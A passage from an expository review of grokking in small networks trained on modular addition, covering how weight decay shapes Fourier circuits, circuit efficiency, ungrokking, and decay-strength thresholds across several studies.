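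Ablation shows that the network's answers depend on the key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the removed components had been increasing the loss. When they instead deleted only the ten directions from the neurons' outputs, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that results from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

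Four more runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm, so it seems to be a stable result of this set-up. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### Three phases of training

Accuracy on held-out pairs shows when the network starts answering correctly, but not when the underlying circuit forms, so Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit with restricted and excluded loss, the two ablation measures described earlier. They wrote each logit as a sum of waves in a and b. To compute restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. A low restricted loss means that the circuit can produce the right answers without the rest of the network.

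Excluded loss leaves out the key frequencies. A low value means the network can still answer the training pairs from memory, and a rising value means it depends increasingly on the circuit. Both measures require the finished network's key frequencies, so researchers can compute them only after training.

They divided the run into three phases:

- **Memorisation, to about epoch 1,400.** The training loss and the excluded loss fall together. Restricted loss stays high, and the Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the weights hardly changes. In Nanda and colleagues' account, fitting the training pairs pushes the weights up until weight decay balances the push.
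- **Circuit formation, to about epoch 9,400.** Training and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly, and the Gini coefficient rises slowly.
- **Cleanup, to about epoch 14,000.** Restricted loss continues to fall, excluded loss levels off, and test loss drops suddenly. The sum of squared weights falls steeply while the Gini coefficient rises steeply.

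Test accuracy thus jumps after the circuit has largely formed. Before the jump, the remaining memorised answers interfere with the circuit on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay removes these answers because the circuit fits the training data with smaller weights.

The Gini coefficient could rise without the circuit dropping frequencies or changing at all. If the memorised answers occupy many frequencies weakly, removing them concentrates the weights in the frequencies that the circuit already uses. In fact, the five key waves in the logits grew stronger during training.

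Runs with more data also suggest that cleanup isn't what keeps the number of frequencies low. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, and still with λ = 1, the networks generalised at once, with no long period of memorisation to clean up. They still had only two to four key frequencies. (In the run with two, the wave formula explained just 64% of the variance in the logits, so the count may be incomplete.)

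### The run without weight decay

With λ = 0 and the same 30% of pairs, the network memorised the training data and never generalised. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed, and that weight decay does more than uncover a finished circuit hidden by the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on this task unless they used weight decay or another regulariser, such as dropout.

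The comparison is strong evidence that weight decay determined which algorithm the network learned in this set-up. It is weaker evidence about the number of frequencies, because a network that has only memorised has no wave circuit in which to count them. The two runs therefore can't show whether a generalising network trained without weight decay would use few frequencies or many.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

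The training loss was already close to zero during the long circuit-formation phase, but tiny improvements in it might still have driven the change. In the preprint *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) looked for the same pattern at a loss that is level but well above zero. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, and chose to measure the period from step 4,500 to step 12,000 before starting the runs.

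In all 20 runs, the networks classified every training pair correctly throughout this period, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of the hidden features' variation that depends only on a + b also rose, from about 0.02 to 0.12. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were good enough for the task well before the network's own output layer used them fully.

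In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 89 and 113, held-out accuracy also approached 100% while the training loss rose. The training loss is therefore a poor guide to when a network's structure has settled, and someone who stops a run when the loss levels off may analyse a circuit that is still forming.

These experiments did not use AdamW. Apart from weight decay, each step had a fixed length however small the gradient, so the weights could keep moving when the loss was flat, even without decay. The results therefore don't show that weight decay caused the change in the features. The share that depends on a + b also doesn't measure how many frequencies the network uses, since it can be high with one frequency or with all of them.

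### Clock and Pizza

A circular embedding does not show which algorithm a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms that start from the same circular embedding. They call one of them, Fourier multiplication, the Clock because it adds angles the way one adds hours on a clock face.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example above, 100 and 20 lie at 140.2 and 172.0 degrees. Their midpoint lies inside the circle at 156.1 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 312.2 degrees, the angle of 7. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Finding the line requires absolute values, which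 ReLU neurons can compute easily, and no multiplication of the inputs.

The two algorithms give the logits different forms:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. At frequency 14, it is 0.96 for 100 and 20 but only 0.014 for 1 and 5, because 1 and 5 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. At frequency 35, the factor for 1 and 5 is 0.73. A Pizza network therefore has another reason to need several frequencies, because each one fails on a different set of pairs.

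Zhong and colleagues confirmed this in a network whose attention weights they had held constant. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three. A network with ordinary attention, which used the Clock algorithm, got every sum right with three circles.

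In experiments that varied the network's width and how much of the attention mechanism it kept, networks with more attention tended towards the Clock algorithm, while those with less attention or greater width tended towards the Pizza. Both algorithms reached perfect accuracy. A network's design can therefore change which algorithm it learns, even when the embeddings look alike.

For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the embedding also contained a companion circle, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circle lay close together. The companions could have covered the main circles' weak pairs, but they contributed little to the finished network's answers and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early in training to help with these pairs and lose their influence later, as weight decay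 prunes the network. If so, weight decay reduced the number of working frequencies in this case. The companions remain visible in the embedding, however, so counting circles there would give six instead of three.

Many successful networks didn't have circular embeddings. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, requiring the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so some of the other networks may have come close to meeting it. But in some, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these solutions for later.

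### Circles become more common with stronger decay

*Clustering and Alignment* (Mușat, 2024), a workshop paper, tests weight decay directly. Mușat trained a simplified transformer to add modulo 17. The model had constant attention, 32 hidden neurons and only two numbers in each embedding, so the whole embedding can be plotted on a page. He ran 100 random starting points for each of four decay coefficients, using Adam with decoupled decay and a learning rate of 0.01.

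| λ | Runs with a circle | Held-out accuracy, circles | Held-out accuracy, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 100 | – | 18.2% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 100 | 77.4% | 34.8% |
| 0.6 | 12 of 100 | 65.9% | 51.6% |
| 1.0 | 18 of 100 | 60.4% | 46.7% |

Circles never appeared without weight decay and became more common as it increased, but even at λ = 1 they formed in fewer than a fifth of the runs. Most of the other runs produced grids, often with defects. Like a circle, a grid can support a general rule, because pairs with the same sum can land on the same point. Weight decay also made the grids more regular, reducing the average number of defects from 102 at λ = 0 to 32 at λ = 1.

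Mușat attributes the circles to weight decay's effect on the hidden layer. Small weights and biases keep the lines where the ReLU neurons switch on close to the centre of the plane. The neurons then distinguish pairs mainly by direction, and training pulls pairs with the same sum onto common lines through the centre, as the Pizza algorithm requires.

To test the explanation, he replaced the network with 17 particles that moved under two kinds of force, one that groups or separates pair sums and one that aligns them. Out of 100 simulations at each strength of the alignment force, circles formed in 0 at strength 0.5, 17 at strength 1 and 56 at strength 2. He wrote the force formulas by hand, so the simulations show that such forces are enough to produce circles, but not that weight decay exerts them in this form. They also can't show whether weight decay limits the number of frequencies, because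 a two-dimensional embedding has room for only one circle.

### A small norm can favour every frequency

Small weights do not always mean few frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give a clear counterexample in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, which studies networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. They looked for the network with the largest margin for a fixed weight size. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the input pair where this lead is smallest. Under suitable conditions, minimising the loss with a very weak penalty on the weights leads towards this network.

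In any network with the largest margin, each neuron provably uses a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency, which means 56 for addition modulo 113. The proof requires training on all possible pairs and at least 4(p − 1) neurons for modulus p, or 448 when p = 113. It also uses a particular norm, based on the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors.

The scores from the worked example help explain the result. Suppose the strengths of all frequencies add up to 1. At each frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the scores of the 112 wrong answers add up to −1, because all 113 scores sum to zero. The right answer's average lead over the wrong ones is therefore 1 + 1/112, or about 1.01, however the strength is divided among the frequencies. The smallest lead equals this average only when all the leads are equal, which requires all 56 frequencies to have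 the same strength. The smallest lead is 0.0015 when all the strength is in one frequency and 0.48 when it is split equally among the five key frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues trained such networks on addition modulo 71, using gradient descent with a small penalty of the same form. The networks approached the predicted margin. Each neuron used one frequency, and each network as a whole used all of them. They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, in which the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights.

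A preference for small weights can therefore limit each neuron to one frequency while the network as a whole uses as many frequencies as possible. Nanda and colleagues' transformer was wide enough to meet the theorem's requirement, and its neurons also mostly kept to one frequency, but it used only five frequencies in total. Unlike the networks in the theorem, it had attention and ReLU neurons, was trained on only 30% of the pairs, and used strong weight decay. Any of these differences could explain why it used so few frequencies.

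The number of matrices could be another reason the network comes to rely on a few frequencies. With the cubed norm, the penalty on a squaring neuron is proportional to the strength of its contribution, so dividing a contribution among several neurons doesn't change the total penalty. The same is true of an L2 penalty when two weights are multiplied, but with more factors the penalty is lower when the strength is concentrated. If a frequency's strength s is the product of four weights, the lowest L2 penalty is 2√s (leaving out λ). One frequency of strength 4 then has a penalty of 4, while two of strength 2 have a combined penalty of 5.7.

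In the transformer, a wave passes through six matrices between the embedding and the logits, so this effect could favour a small number of frequencies. A single frequency would not be enough, because the correct answer needs a clear lead over the wrong ones. The estimate makes a handful of frequencies plausible, but it does not predict that there will be five. It also treats each frequency as a separate path through the network and assumes an L2 penalty, which AdamW only approximates.

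## Why the rule displaces the memorised answers

A network that has memorised its training pairs already answers them correctly, so the training data do little to change it further. Yet in Nanda and colleagues' runs with weight decay, the memorised answers disappeared and the rule for addition remained. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the rule needing smaller weights than the memorised answers to produce the same logits.

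### The efficiency argument

Suppose a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, each of which gets every training pair right, and the network adds their logits. Multiplying the logits by any factor above 1 then lowers the loss, because it raises the probability of the correct answers. The weights would therefore keep growing without weight decay, which stops them at the point where further growth would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

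Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. If the generalising circuit is the more efficient one, training can lower the penalised loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, even if the total logits on the training pairs stay the same. Accuracy on new pairs rises as the memorising circuit weakens, because that circuit gives wrong answers on them.

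This explains why the generalising circuit replaces the memorised answers. To explain the delay beforehand, we must also assume that the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly than it memorises the answers. Nanda and colleagues' measurements support this assumption for modular addition, but Varma and colleagues leave open why it holds.

With enough training examples, the rule should need a smaller weight norm than memorising. A rule that works for all pairs needs the same norm when the training set gains another pair, whereas a memorising circuit needs a larger one to store the extra answer. With very few examples, memorising should need the smaller norm, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two norms are equal.

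For example, suppose that producing a certain logit takes a sum of squared weights of 600 with the rule, and 0.5 for each stored answer with memorising. The two sums are equal at 1,200 examples. Linear growth keeps the arithmetic simple, but the argument only requires the sum for memorising to rise with the number of examples.

How the network divides its logits between the circuits depends on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit that costs C at strength 1 then costs C·w^(2/κ) at strength w. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is 2 or more, the cheaper circuit takes over completely. If κ is below 2, both circuits survive, with strengths in the ratio

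rule : memorising = (C_mem / C_rule)^(κ/(2 − κ)).

The table applies this to the example, using κ = 1.2, for which the exponent is 1.5.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Rule's share of the logits, κ = 1.2 | Rule's share, κ of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 600 | 11% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 50% | tie |
| 2,400 | 1,200 | 600 | 74% | 100% |
| 4,800 | 2,400 | 600 | 89% | 100% |

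The decay coefficient λ multiplies both penalties, so changing it does not move the point where they are equal. The theory therefore predicts that the rule needs weight decay to replace the memorised answers, but that the strength of the decay affects only how long the replacement takes, not which circuit remains.

Varma and colleagues checked in a small simulation that these premises are enough to produce grokking. Each circuit was a fixed table of answers, multiplied by a strength that was itself the product of two trainable numbers. One number started at zero. The other started at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the rule, which made the rule slower to learn because each number grows in proportion to the other. At equal strength, the memorising circuit had four times the weight penalty of the rule, as in the last row of the table. The rule hardly grew until about step 2,500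 and then replaced the memorised answers. When they gave the rule the larger penalty instead, it never grew. When both circuits started with the same learning speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues then trained transformers of the same size as Nanda and colleagues' on addition modulo 113. To measure the weight norm needed for memorising alone, they gave the training pairs random answers, which no rule can predict. To measure the weight norm needed for the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed more weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same amount for every dataset size.

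Individual runs varied widely, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that the rule's efficiency may depend on which key frequencies the network uses. Tests with random answers may also make memorising real sums look less efficient than it is. Since a + b equals b + a, a network can store one answer for both pairs, which it can't do when the answers are random.

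If memorising needs smaller weights than the rule does below the critical size, a network that already uses the rule should switch to memorising when training continues on a dataset smaller than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect before observing it and named it ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds for each size. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%.

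Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the rule still gave the right answer for every remaining pair, so the error on the data does not obviously explain why the network replaced it. Accuracy also dropped at almost the same dataset size for every decay coefficient tested, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking occurred in many of nine further tasks, which involved modular arithmetic and permutations, and in most of these the decay coefficient again made no difference to the dataset size at which it began.

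Near the critical size, neither circuit should dominate, and a network might settle at an intermediate accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 clearly ended in this state. The example they show reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many other networks stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

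The simple model has trouble explaining lasting mixtures of circuits. A transformer multiplies more than two matrices, so κ should exceed 2, and in that case only one circuit should survive. Mixtures may last because a real network could drop some stored answers and keep others, whereas the model gives each circuit a single strength.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had previously learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, Varma and colleagues found that networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, which had therefore missed a better solution. Efficiency determines which solution is best under the penalty, but training doesn't always find it.

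In a typical run, the competition also began later than one might expect from the theory. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the logits from both circuits rose while the total weight norm fell, possibly because weight decay was removing weights that neither circuit needed. The test loss only began to fall at about step 3,500. The logit measurements are approximate because both circuits favour the right answer on training pairs, and the method counts some of the memorising circuit's contribution as the rule's.

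A similar takeover occurs in sparse parity, a task in which only a few digits of a long row determine the answer. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) describe grokking there as a competition between a dense and a sparse subnetwork. Varma and colleagues, summarising that work, say the sparse subnetwork produces the logits that generalise and grows as the network groks. The subnetwork that takes over here also has fewer parts, which suits a task whose rule ignores most of the input, but the efficiency argument depends only on weight norms and doesn't require sparsity.

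### Weight decay as a cause of feature learning

The efficiency argument assumes that both circuits already exist, so it doesn't explain how the rule forms. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, a preprint by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), proposes that weight decay helps create the rule by preventing the network from fitting its training data exactly.

The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every two training examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. While this table stays constant, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and researchers call the training lazy. When the table changes, the network is learning new features, and they call the training rich.

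Consider a single pattern in the correct answers, such as one wave in modular addition, and let Λ stand for how easily training steps can change the network's output along that pattern. Pracher and colleagues showed that in a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error and an L2 penalty, the early, lazy phase leaves a fixed fraction of the pattern unlearned:

2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where λ is measured relative to the scale of the loss. With λ = 0.1, the fraction is 2% for a pattern with Λ = 9.8, but 50% for one with Λ = 0.2. The network can still classify every training pair correctly, because the right answer only has to score higher than the others.

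The remaining error continues to act on the weights. If correcting it also strengthens the features that produce the pattern, Λ grows, while weight decay pulls it down. Once the error has settled at its current level, the result is

rate of change of Λ = 2λ · (a·y/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ),

where y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers and a measures how much the error strengthens the features. Both terms in the brackets are multiplied by λ. Weight decay leaves the error that makes Λ grow, and it also limits that growth. For a pattern that isn't part of the correct answers, y is zero and Λ shrinks to zero.

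This would explain why features keep changing after the network has fitted its data. However, Pracher and colleagues assume rather than prove that a is positive and roughly constant, and they follow one pattern at a time. The theory also doesn't explain why a network keeps only a few frequencies. The correct answers in modular addition contain every frequency with equal strength, so they support each one equally. A preference for a few would have to come from competition between the frequencies, which the calculation leaves out.

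Pracher and colleagues tested the importance of early features with 40 pairs of small MLPs that learned addition modulo 97. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and training data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one of them was trained with an added penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of another trained network. The penalised networks reached 50% accuracy on held-out examples after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the unpenalised ones. The better features therefore had an effect that lasted after the penalty ended, although the other network's kernel may also have passed on other information about the task.

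The theory also predicts when generalisation occurs. Since λ sets how fast Λ changes, the delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), the time constant of weight decay. In a run of fixed length, the lowest learning rate at which a network generalises before the run ends should then be inversely proportional to λ.

To see whether this holds for a transformer, Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 small ones on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of η and λ. They used plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty and ran every network for 60,000 steps. For λ between 0.00001 and 0.0003, the boundary between memorising and generalising networks was close to

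η = 0.0000169/λ.

Multiplying ηλ by 60,000 steps gives 1.01, so a network generalised before training ended if the run lasted at least about one time constant. This figure applies only to this set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' network took about ten time constants. All 1,890 networks shared one random seed and one division of the data, so the grid doesn't show how much the boundary varies by chance.

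The transformer results support the predicted timing more than the proposed mechanism. The theory assumes that scaling all weights scales the output by a fixed power. In transformers, biases, attention and layer normalisation prevent this. For MLPs, where the assumption holds, Pracher and colleagues could fit their full formula to the boundary, but only by multiplying the predicted times by about 25. In the fitted curve, Λ rose by just 0.03% before the network generalised. Pracher and colleagues therefore don't treat the fitted values as measurements of how much the features grew.

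### A delay without new features

A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can also arise in a model that learns no features. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct value of w₂ is zero, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training soon finds the right w₁, but w₂ has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay changes it. If w₂ starts at 5, predictions for new inputs remain poor until weight decay has shrunk it. Reaching 0.05 takes ln(100), or about 4.6, time constants of 1/(ηλ) steps each, which is about 4,600 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

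Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, a single-author preprint, generalises this example. In a linear model, some changes to the weights affect the outputs on new inputs but not on the training examples. Along these directions only weight decay acts, so whatever the random starting weights contributed fades at a fixed rate. For gradient descent with momentum β and an L2 penalty, the delay is approximately

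(1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(starting size/acceptable size).

With decoupled decay, in the form that Kim analyses, the delay no longer includes the factor (1 − β), so at β = 0.95 the same η and λ give a delay about twenty times as long. Training with an L2 penalty and training with decoupled decay may therefore differ in speed at equal settings, even when both reach the same solution.

Kim also trained an MLP on addition modulo 17, starting from weights five times their usual size. In one run, the network fitted its training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs after about 10,500. Across 27 combinations of η, λ and β, the time to reach 90% was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) among the runs that reached it. All runs used the same starting weights and data split.

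However, the details did not fit a model with fixed features. At step 2,000, Kim identified the directions that should matter and tracked them from there. The weights along these directions decayed several times more slowly than predicted, which he attributes to the network learning new features. So the delay was proportional to the decay time constant even though the linear account did not describe what happened inside the network. Pracher and colleagues likewise point out that this kind of timing can't show whether a network is learning features, because any process limited by the speed of weight decay will be slower when ηλ is smaller.

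### Grokking without weight decay

All three accounts depend on weight decay, but Alethea Power and colleagues observed grokking without it in their original experiments. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent tends to produce efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. This would explain why grokking becomes slower, but doesn't always disappear, as λ falls.

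Others have proposed causes that do not involve weight size. Thilak and colleagues (2022) suggested that slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss late in training with adaptive optimisers, could be responsible, particularly without weight decay. Slingshots can't be the only cause, because most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without them.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a change from lazy to rich training. Pracher and colleagues report that Kumar's group could induce or remove grokking with a parameter that controls how lazy the training is, in modular addition, polynomial regression and digit recognition. If so, the delay depends on how far the network starts from the rich regime, in which it learns features. Weight decay may be one of several things that move the network into that regime.

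Numerical precision may also affect runs without weight decay, as Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Rounding in the loss calculation can cause a problem. The cross-entropy loss on an example is ln(1 + s), where s is the sum of e^(−lead) over all wrong answers and each lead is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + s rounds to 1 once s falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If one wrong answer contributes nearly all of s, this happens at a lead of about 17. The computed loss is then exactly zero, although a larger lead would still lower the true loss.

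Without weight decay, nothing in the loss stops the logits from growing to this point, and training may stall before the rule has formed. A network that fails to generalise at λ = 0 may therefore have failed because it reached a numerical limit. Weight decay would still be useful in that case, but for a different reason than circuit efficiency.

Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found grokking in modular arithmetic with a kernel method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features this method learns implement the same Fourier algorithm as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Learning this algorithm therefore doesn't require weight decay in a transformer, though kernel regression also favours solutions with a small norm.

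These results show that grokking does not always require weight decay. They are compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that their transformer needed weight decay or another regulariser, because that finding applies to a fixed architecture, loss and share of training pairs.

The architecture can also distort comparisons between runs. Efficiency relates the size of the logits to the size of the weights, but layer normalisation cancels the scale of some weights, so the measure means little for them. Singh and colleagues found that moving the normalisation was enough to change how soon their networks generalised.

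A fixed factor on the output matters in a similar way. If a network multiplies its logits by 10 before computing the loss, it needs smaller weights to be equally confident, so the same λ adds less to its loss. Two networks with the same decay coefficient can therefore be under quite different pressure to become efficient.

### Separating the norm from the representation

In a preprint, Truong and colleagues question whether the weight norm drives the change at all. They measured spectral entropy, which is 1 if the activity just before the output layer varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with λ = 1, spectral entropy fell before the networks generalised. The total weight norm rose and then levelled off, so grokking can occur without a falling norm.

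To prevent the entropy from falling, Truong and colleagues replaced 10% of each example's activity with that of another example at every training step. The networks then generalised about 5,000 steps later than those trained without mixing, which took 14,360 steps on average. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). In a further experiment, they also rescaled the weights to keep their norm the same as in the runs without mixing. Of these 30 networks, 28 generalised within 50,000 steps, on average about 8,300 steps later than the unmixed ones. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of generalisation.

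The experiment shows that the total norm does not determine the timing, but it does not isolate entropy as the cause. Mixing also gives the output layer partly wrong information about each example, which could slow learning by itself. Rescaling the weights may have added to the delay, and none of the three conditions included rescaling without mixing. In five further runs, entropy fell as Fourier waves grew in the activity, with an average correlation of −0.82, so falling entropy may be another sign that the circuit is forming. Entropy also fell in MLPs that never generalised.

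The result also doesn't contradict the efficiency argument, which concerns how much norm each circuit needs to produce its logits. Two networks can have the same total norm and divide it differently between the rule and the memorised answers. All these runs used weight decay of λ = 1, so they can't show what happens without it.

### What efficiency can and cannot predict

The efficiency account remains the best explanation for the effect of dataset size. In Kim's theory, the number of examples does not affect the rate of decay, and he does not claim to predict how the delay depends on that number. A penalty that rises with every stored answer explains why there is a critical dataset size and why a network returns to memorising when researchers remove most of its examples. It doesn't explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks towards that size.

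Varma and colleagues think the same idea may apply to a result from language-like tasks. In work they cite, transformers learned to use examples supplied in their input. Those trained without weight decay later switched to answers stored in their weights, while those trained with it kept using the examples. A method for reading the input is a general rule, so the size of the weights it needs should not rise with the amount of training data.

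The account is harder to apply to large language models. Spelling, grammar and arithmetic all contribute to the same predictions, and no single circuit gets every training example right, so there is no clear way to compare the weight norms that circuits need for equal performance. Varma and colleagues also expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning, whereas the sharp transition in modular addition depends on a gap between efficient circuits that are learned slowly and inefficient ones that are learned quickly.

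Even in modular addition, the rule that displaces the memorised answers need not have few components. A rule that uses every frequency, as in Morwani and colleagues' theorem, could displace them just as well as one that uses five, provided it needed less weight norm than memorisation did.

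## From too little to too much: varying the strength on modular arithmetic

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network kept its memorised answers. When weight decay is used, its strength, λ, can affect whether a network generalises, how long it takes to do so, and what structure it has after training. Most experiments measure the first two.

Nanda and colleagues' own comparison of strengths was small. When they reduced the modulus from 113 to 53, the network failed to generalise at λ = 1 but succeeded at λ = 5. According to the efficiency argument, λ should affect only how long generalisation takes, so the run at λ = 1 might have succeeded with longer training.

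At modulus 113, weaker weight decay made generalisation slower. Nanda and colleagues state this in Appendix D.1 and in the caption of its figure, but the epoch counts they give there show the opposite. The counts look swapped, so they are not a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

### Time to generalise

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports grokking times for five weight decay strengths. Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 300,000 weights on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at once. The two operations share every layer except the last, where each has its own output matrix. A second set of runs added a third operation, x² + y². All runs used AdamW with a learning rate of η = 0.001 and trained on half of the input pairs, with three random seeds per setting.

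The table shows the average number of steps until the network got 90% of held-out additions right. It also gives this number in time constants of weight decay, each of which is 1/(ηλ) steps.

| λ | Two operations: steps | Time constants | Three operations: steps | Time constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13 | 21,100 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8 | 26,300 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 9 | 54,500 | 16 |
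| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9 | 82,200 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 10 | 179,900 | 18 |

With two operations and λ between 0.1 and 0.5, training takes 8 to 10 time constants, about as many as for Nanda and colleagues' network. Training time in this range is therefore almost inversely proportional to λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 shortens training by only 18%, so something other than the speed of decay must limit the fastest runs. The number of time constants hardly changes near λ = 0.3, where Xu describes a change of regime.

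How quickly a network generalises depends as much on the task as on the coefficient. At λ = 1, networks that learned only addition needed 2,500 to 3,100 steps, less than a quarter of the average for networks that learned two operations. No network generalised at λ = 0, although some of these runs lasted only 50,000 steps, about half as many as networks learning two operations needed at λ = 0.1.

### The weakest decay that works

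Verma (2026) estimates how much weight decay a network needs to generalise in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also a single-author preprint. (Verma is not the Varma of the efficiency argument.) The main network has four layers, eight attention heads per layer and about 820,000 weights, and it learns addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs. Verma trained it 210 times with AdamW, using 13 values of λ with 10 to 30 random seeds each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs that generalised at each value.

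The curve crosses one half at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, roughly 90% to 100% of the runs generalised, and the time they took fell by a factor of about 13, from 1,090 epochs to 83.

The threshold depends on how long training lasts. Verma calculates how strong the decay must be for the weight norm to complete 99% of its fall before the run ends:

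λ = ln(100)/(η·κ·T).

Here T is the length of the run, 20,000 epochs, and κ is a correction factor of 18.6, which Verma estimated from one run. The resulting threshold is 0.0124, inside the measured interval. Other seeds gave values of κ as low as 8, which would put the threshold at 0.028.

Verma attributes κ to the way AdamW rescales its steps, but much of it may arise because the formula counts epochs, whereas weight decay acts at every step. With 4,704 training pairs in batches of 512, an epoch has nine or ten steps, so AdamW's rescaling would account for only a factor of about two.

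According to the formula, doubling the length of the run would halve the threshold. The value 0.0158 is therefore best understood as the weakest decay that works in a run of this length, like the boundary in Pracher and colleagues' grid of learning rates. A network with slightly weaker decay might still lose its memorised answers if it trained for longer.

Verma's other runs also suggest that the threshold is not constant. In a later experiment, all ten untreated networks at λ = 0.015 generalised, although the curve predicts that slightly fewer than half would. A larger set of runs covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, for 10,000 epochs each. Pooling the four operations gave a threshold of 0.0077, with an interval that does not overlap the first one.

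Verma also tested networks without attention. The threshold for addition was 0.0511 for an MLP, 0.0365 for an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one token at a time) and 0.0144 for Mamba (a newer design that also reads this way). These networks differ in size as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show why some need more decay.

Thresholds and times give little information about interpretability, because a network that uses five frequencies and one that uses all 56 would both count as having generalised.

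### Too much decay

At λ = 10, Verma's network never learned the task, and all the heads in a layer ended up with identical attention patterns. One would expect this if decay shrinks the query and key matrices almost to zero, since every head then weights all available positions equally instead of selecting particular ones.

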